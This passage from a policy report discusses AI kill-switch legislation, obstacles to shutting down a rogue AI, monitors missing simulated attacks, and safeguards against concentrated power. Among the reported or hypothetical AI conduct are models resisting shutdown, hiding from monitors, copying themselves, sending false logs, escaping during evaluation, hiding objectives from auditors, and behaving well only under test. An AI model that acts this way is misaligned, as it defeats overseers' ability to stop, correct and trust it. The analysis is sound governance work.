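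Covered companies would need the technical ability to shut down a model, cut off all its users, or suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown, hiding from a monitor, and unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage.

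The bill also counts loss of control, which it defines as a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. AI models often do this in small ways, so an official who wanted an excuse might soon find one.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic in September. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or about a sixth of Anthropic's daily revenue in May 2026.

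The bill has some protections against abuse. An order must be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary must report it to Congress. The company must preserve the model's weights, so it could restore the model later. But the bill sets no end date for an order.

The power to suspend individual accounts is the easiest part of the bill to abuse. After an incident, officials could order a company to cut off a customer they thought might cause another incident, break the law or violate the company's terms of service. Only the company could appeal, and a large company might decide not to challenge the government over one customer.

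*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to both the June shutdown and the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not have applied to either. A jailbreak like the one officials feared in June is not obviously a covered incident. The bill also exempts structured testing, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when they broke into Hugging Face, though a court might decide that the exemption ended when the models escaped. The bill does not restrict older powers, so an official who could not meet its conditions could still try another export-control letter.

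### California's proposal

California may create a kill switch of its own. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom used the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to ask for advice on requiring one for frontier models, with an independent organization regularly checking that it worked. Under the recommendations, released on November 18, companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

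The state would use this shutdown power if companies refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies would also have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, down from 15 days. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators could introduce bills starting December 7.

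If California also had a shutdown switch, AI would be easier to stop, much as it would be if more signatures were required to keep it running. A president who shut down a favored company's rivals could not be sure that California would let the favored company keep running. But a company that both governments disliked would be worse off, because either one could stop it.

The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. This power comes closer to directing AI than an emergency shutdown does, because officials would decide how much of a particular kind of research a company's AI could do. Equal caps would slow every company, but a governor who could set a different cap for each could choose which one led.

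### Why cutting the power would be slow

Officials would struggle to stop an AI system without help from the people running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity fast enough.

They describe six increasingly drastic responses. The developer or the company using the AI notices the problem, someone revokes the system's passwords and network access, the developer shuts down the model, the data center's operator shuts down the building, network companies disconnect it, and finally the electricity supplier cuts its power. Each can fail. For example, the AI might have accounts nobody knows about, or copies running on hardware the developer does not control. To disconnect a building from the internet, officials would have to reach many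 private companies, and a single missed connection could keep the AI online.

Officials would also have to find the data center running the model. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so many smaller and less visible sites could do it. Backup generators and batteries are another obstacle, since on-site power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. The law is also unclear. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to force an unwilling company to act is through the courts, which takes time.

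Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that adapts a frontier model for hacking work and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. Colgan and colleagues say cutting the power would probably not work at all if an AI could copy itself to other computers faster than officials could issue an order.

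These obstacles do much more to protect a rogue AI from shutdown than to protect the public from officials who abuse shutdown powers. A company has a known address, a bank account and employees who could go to prison, so it will usually obey an order long before anyone cuts its power. Officials trying to seize control might also be willing to wait a week for a court to rule. The legal obstacles matter least in the gravest crisis, when, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge, officials might quickly disregard them.

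### Whether a switch would be worth the risk

The strongest case for a government shutdown switch is that a company might be unable or unwilling to stop its own model. A willing company can act faster than a government. Axios reports that under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause a suspicious agent unless they find within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. But monitors miss things. In ten trials with 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitor missed the same 20 every time and caught only eight consistently.

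Supporters also want Congress to settle the rules before a crisis. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly" use an export law in June. A law made for the purpose could limit what officials may do and guarantee a hearing in court. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* recommends regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months. Drills would test the switch, but they would also accustom companies to obeying shutdown orders.

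One objection is that attackers could use the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the rogue-AI scenarios behind the bill as science fiction and predicts that the switch would cause a disaster. This objection is fairly weak against a rule that companies must be able to stop their own models, because Anthropic was already able to switch off two models within hours in June. It is much stronger against licensed chips, because a hostile government that destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable all the chips that relied on them. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and having several signers. These measures would help, but someone would still have to defend the system for as long as the chips were in use.

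The other objection is that the government would abuse a shutdown switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that central control of computing could let leading AI companies capture their regulators, and could suppress academic and open-source research. In response, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that several parties should have to authorize any slowdown or loss of a license, and that the rules should expire unless someone renews them. It also recommends open technical standards, because a system owned by one company or country would strengthen whoever was already ahead.

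Another reply is to build hardware that can only prove what a chip has been doing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such a system would add little to a government's power, because it could not stop a chip from running and the chip's user could refuse an illegal demand for proof. That is an advantage over licensed chips if users can refuse safely. A government that treated every refusal as a violation could still punish the user, but because the chip would keep running, it would have to do so openly, through an order or a court.

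## Which safeguards would matter most

Hardware that can only prove what a chip has been doing helps only if someone acts on that proof. Most other safeguards against concentrated control also rely on people, so they could fail when a ruler least needs other people's cooperation.

A good safeguard should be in place before the crisis, because frightened legislators are more likely to grant powers than to limit them. The person it restrains should not be able to remove it alone. It should also still work when few human enforcers remain, because that is when control could become irreversible. The table ranks eight safeguards, with the most important first:

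| Safeguard | In place before a crisis? | Can the person it restrains remove it alone? | Works with few human enforcers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Possibly, since armies still have few robots | Yes, unless several people must approve retraining | Yes |
| A law on restricting AI models | Possibly in 2027 | No, but a president might rely on other powers | Only while officials obey courts |
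| Audits for secret loyalties | Partly, but the methods are immature | Yes, unless a law requires them | Yes, if auditors have trustworthy tools |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Yes | Partly, by canceling contracts | Yes, if their models fail independently |
| Independent evaluators and investigators | Evaluators yes, investigators only with a new law | Partly | They could expose a problem but not stop it |
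| Rules for a centralized project | Yes, if Congress writes them early | Not if they are in a law | Partly |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly | Not if it is in a law, but officials might not enforce it | Less and less |
| Shared civilian and intelligence authority | Yes | Usually | No |

This order gives the most weight to the last test, because people can eventually correct almost any mistake if they keep the power to do so. The law should come first for someone mainly worried about the next two years, because robots won't be doing most of a soldier's work by then, and Congress would probably have to pass a law anyway to make the other safeguards hard to remove.

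### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should obey the people they work for only within the law. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would design the agents to refuse illegal actions, including violations of core constitutional and criminal law. AI models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so programmers would not have to translate those laws into code. The agents themselves would also have legal duties.

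This safeguard would fill a gap in how the law restrains presidents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The soldiers and officials who carry out a president's orders do not have that immunity, but if AI replaced them, prosecutors might have no one to charge.

Requiring AI agents to refuse unlawful orders raises the hard question of who decides what is unlawful. In February 2025 President Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's interpretations of the law as controlling. An AI agent that followed the same rule would almost never refuse the president. If the developer decided instead, a private company would have a veto over the military, which the Pentagon said it would not accept from Anthropic.

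Courts are a better choice, but they can take months. An agent could predict what a court would decide and act on the prediction until a judge ruled. It could also treat doubtful orders differently depending on the stakes, refusing to use force against civilians if it had serious doubts but carrying out an order to move supplies.

A ruler could still give the machines false information. Whether it is lawful to shoot people in a square may depend on whether they are armed. A ruler who controlled the cameras could make them appear armed to the machines, while human soldiers can sometimes see for themselves.

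A ruler might also make repression legal. The day after the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Germany's president signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties, and the police used it to arrest thousands of communists. Law-following robots would have helped with the arrests, but human police made them anyway. Many attempts to seize power are also plainly illegal. When South Korea's president sent troops into the National Assembly in 2024, the constitution gave him no power to stop legislators from voting to end martial law. A robot that understood the constitution would have had good grounds to refuse to enter.

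Developers can retrain a model, so a president could order the military to remove the refusals. This safeguard passes the second test only if any change needs approval from several people who do not all answer to the president. Some designs for licensed chips similarly require several signatures. Congress would also have to require refusals in every military system, because a company that added them on its own could lose its contracts. The appeals court in Washington has already let the Pentagon drop Anthropic over a similar worry.

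### A law on restricting models

Congress has three serious frontier AI bills to choose from. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement if it replaced secret rules with public ones, but it would also make the government's veto a normal power that wouldn't expire when an emergency ended.

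Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. She and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with two more members of each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally backed the new version.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the strictest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. The act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" along with due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

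Hashim and colleagues point out that the secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. They worry that this delay is too long for safety. The delay is also a concern for anyone who fears concentrated power, because the secretary could halt models long before most of the new standards applied.

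The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows how a law could both allow and limit emergency orders. The commerce secretary could restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as the risk that it would help someone kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. The secretary could act at once on a preliminary judgment, without warning the developer if there was no time. This provisional order could last at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days.

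The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, with a new finding each time. The bill's time limits are uncomfortably similar to those of two earlier surveillance programs. President Bush renewed the secret wiretapping program about every 45 days, and the special court renewed the collection of telephone records about every 90 days. The bill has better protections than those programs, because the secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish every final order, with redactions. But provisional orders could stay hidden from the public.

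The July text would also keep courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds, until a final order replaced it. A developer could ask for a hearing, but the secretary would choose who ran it. An order as short as the one in June would probably end before a judge could decide whether it was justified.

Under an emergency order, the secretary could also restrict a model's use by "particular persons or categories of persons", which might let a dishonest official cut off political opponents. The order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so officials would not have to issue a new order if a developer replaced the model with one of these.

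The July text's most valuable clause makes this procedure the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. But officials might avoid the clause by giving another reason for a restriction. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. A court might decide that the real reason was fear of a catastrophe, but a developer could not count on that.

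The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict AI models, including open ones, but wants disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override "regardless of the authority used". The override would be weak if it required a new law, since the president could veto that law, as Trump vetoed the resolutions against his border emergency. A rule that ended restrictions unless Congress approved them would be much stronger.

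A clear law would probably protect companies better than a doubtful one, provided that it also limited the president's older powers. It would make emergency orders easier to defend in court, where a company can now argue that officials are misusing an export rule. But Anthropic obeyed the June order even though it could have made that argument, and OpenAI delayed a model without receiving any order.

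Passing any of these bills will take time, and any that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, must be reintroduced. Leicht would rather accept an imperfect law soon than wait, partly because Congress tends to give the executive more power when it legislates after a shock.

### Audits for secret loyalties and several suppliers

AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would be no help if they secretly obeyed someone else. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties. Auditors could examine a model's training data, look for unexplained changes to the model, and test whether it favors the person it is suspected of serving when given the chance.

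There is some evidence that auditing can work. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth failed because it could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Auditors therefore need much more access than customers get.

An audit that finds nothing does not prove that a model is loyal. The researchers in that experiment did not try as hard to hide the objective as a company planning a coup would, and a capable model might behave well whenever it suspected a test. An audit still makes a plot harder, because more people have to miss the plot or keep quiet about it. Audits would be most useful if the auditors' AI tools came from a different company.

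Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty or shared flaw could not affect every robot. In the earlier toy model, a ruler needed 80 of 100 units to obey an unlawful order. When 60 of the units were copies of one law-following model that made a mistake one time in ten, the ruler succeeded about 10% of the time. If three suppliers instead provide 20 of those units each and their models make mistakes independently, the ruler needs all three models to be wrong at once, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

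But the models might share a weakness. If half of each model's risk of error came from a common cause, such as a misleading Justice Department opinion that all three trusted, the ruler's chance would rise to about 5%. More suppliers also mean more companies that might plant a secret loyalty. If each of three suppliers independently had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 27%, though each would control only 20 machines.

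A president could also drop the suppliers whose models refused. The Pentagon has already removed Anthropic's models, and other suppliers will have noticed. Congress could require a minimum number of suppliers and forbid the military to cancel a contract because a model refused an unlawful order. The military might still favor obedient suppliers without admitting why, so buying from several companies works best alongside a rule that every model must refuse unlawful orders.

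### Independent evaluators and incident investigators

Leicht sees outside evaluators as a way to keep expertise from moving entirely into intelligence agencies. If these evaluators are better than the NSA at judging a model, the NSA has a weaker case for doing the job alone.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this duty would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Verifiers would report at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

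Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this private market would take years to set up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions a similar plan for private assessors, suggesting that government testers could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers would be more independent of the AI companies, which would choose and pay their own inspectors under a private system, but less independent of the president. That matters here because the fear is that the president's officials will exaggerate a danger or keep a useful model for themselves.

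Using both government and private evaluators would be better than using only one kind. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators could catch a developer hiding a danger, and private evaluators could challenge officials who invented a danger. Hashim and colleagues report that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, so some private evaluators will start before any bill passes. But the force answers to the president, who could withdraw the requirement just as quickly.

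Private evaluators also need a reason to be careful. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, praised the FRONTIER Act in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet the July text would have shielded licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Their main incentive would have been to keep their licenses and clients.

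After an incident, investigators would find out what had happened. Leicht mentions the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but cannot regulate airlines. In June, no neutral party had the power to settle whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was as dangerous as David Sacks said or as minor as Anthropic said.

Full NTSB investigations often take more than a year, far too long to inform a decision about an emergency order, but the board usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days. An AI investigator that did the same could report early findings to Congress and the public before a 45-day order ran out. The president might still interfere, and Trump removed a member of the NTSB in 2025, so an AI investigator should have some staff or powers that the president does not control. Leicht would prefer to give investigative powers to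 groups outside government.

### Rules for a centralized project

Forethought advises against merging frontier AI projects unless the merger is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government merges them anyway, it should design the merged project so that nobody can use it to take power.

Congress could write a charter that limited what the project's AI may do and barred its use in elections and domestic policing. The project could log every use of its best models and stop anyone, including its director, from using them alone. Congress and the courts could have equally capable models and their own technical staff, so they could independently check what the president's experts told them. The charter could also set a date for returning control to the companies, as Congress did for the railroads in 1918.

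People with the world's best AI could find their way around any charter, so logs and equal access matter more than the charter's stated purposes. A director can ignore a mission statement, but would find it much harder to plot with a model if Congress had its own model that could read the logs. These protections would still fail if the project secretly gave Congress a weaker model or falsified the logs.

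Drafting a charter in advance might also make a centralized project seem more acceptable. But prominent people already want such a project, and without a charter, a government that created one after a disaster would use whatever rules were at hand. A charter would at least give negotiators a better starting point. It ranks only sixth mainly because the project might never exist.

### Whistleblowers and shared authority

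Leicht wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, including those who work where AI companies and the military overlap. California already protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would bar AI companies from punishing employees for reporting serious security weaknesses or violations.

A whistleblower with classified information needs somewhere legal to take it. Congress could let employees go directly to its intelligence committees and to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. Inspectors general offer weaker protection than they used to, since Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. Even so, one person with documents can change a lot, as happened with the surveillance programs after 9/11. The deeper problem is that if AI takes over most research and intelligence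 work, a secret project may have only a handful of employees, all chosen for their loyalty.

Leicht also wants civilian agencies to share authority over AI with intelligence agencies. Civilian agencies do more of their work in public, so Congress can more easily notice and correct their mistakes. The kill-switch bill goes partway by requiring the homeland security secretary to consult other agencies, but the secretary could ignore their advice. The July FRONTIER Act required the commerce secretary to consult a specialist official but explicitly did not require that official's agreement.

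Requiring two agencies to agree would be a stronger safeguard, but both would still work for the president, who could replace an official who refused. Shared authority can reduce mistakes and keep more people informed, but it is a poor defense against a president who intends to abuse emergency powers. Leicht concedes that none of the measures in *Locked Down* would stop a government determined to get its way.

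### What delay could cost

Slowing the government down could kill people. If someone were using a model to design a virus, a commerce secretary who waited for a judge, a second agency and an outside evaluator might act too late to stop them.

Most of these safeguards do not have to delay the first order. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a model immediately and justify the decision later. Congress could keep that speed and still let a judge review the order from the first day. The model would stay offline unless the judge ruled otherwise. A judge might wrongly lift an order and let an attack go ahead, but the same risk would exist under the July text, which would allow court review after day 45.

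Slower procedures make more sense for powers that go beyond stopping a model. Officials who seize a company's weights can keep copies, and a favored developer that receives its rivals' chips may gain a permanent lead. In an emergency, the government might need an AI company's help at once, for example to design a vaccine, but most companies would probably agree to help. If one refused, a judge could hear the case within days. Some people might die during those days, but letting officials take a frontier model whenever they say lives are at risk would be more dangerous.

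Machines that refuse orders could also lead to deaths. For example, they might refuse to storm a building where terrorists are holding hostages because they can't tell who is inside. An army that kept some human soldiers could send them instead. A rescue might need a few dozen people, while controlling a country against its will takes most of an army, so a mixed force could handle many emergencies without being able to support a dictator.
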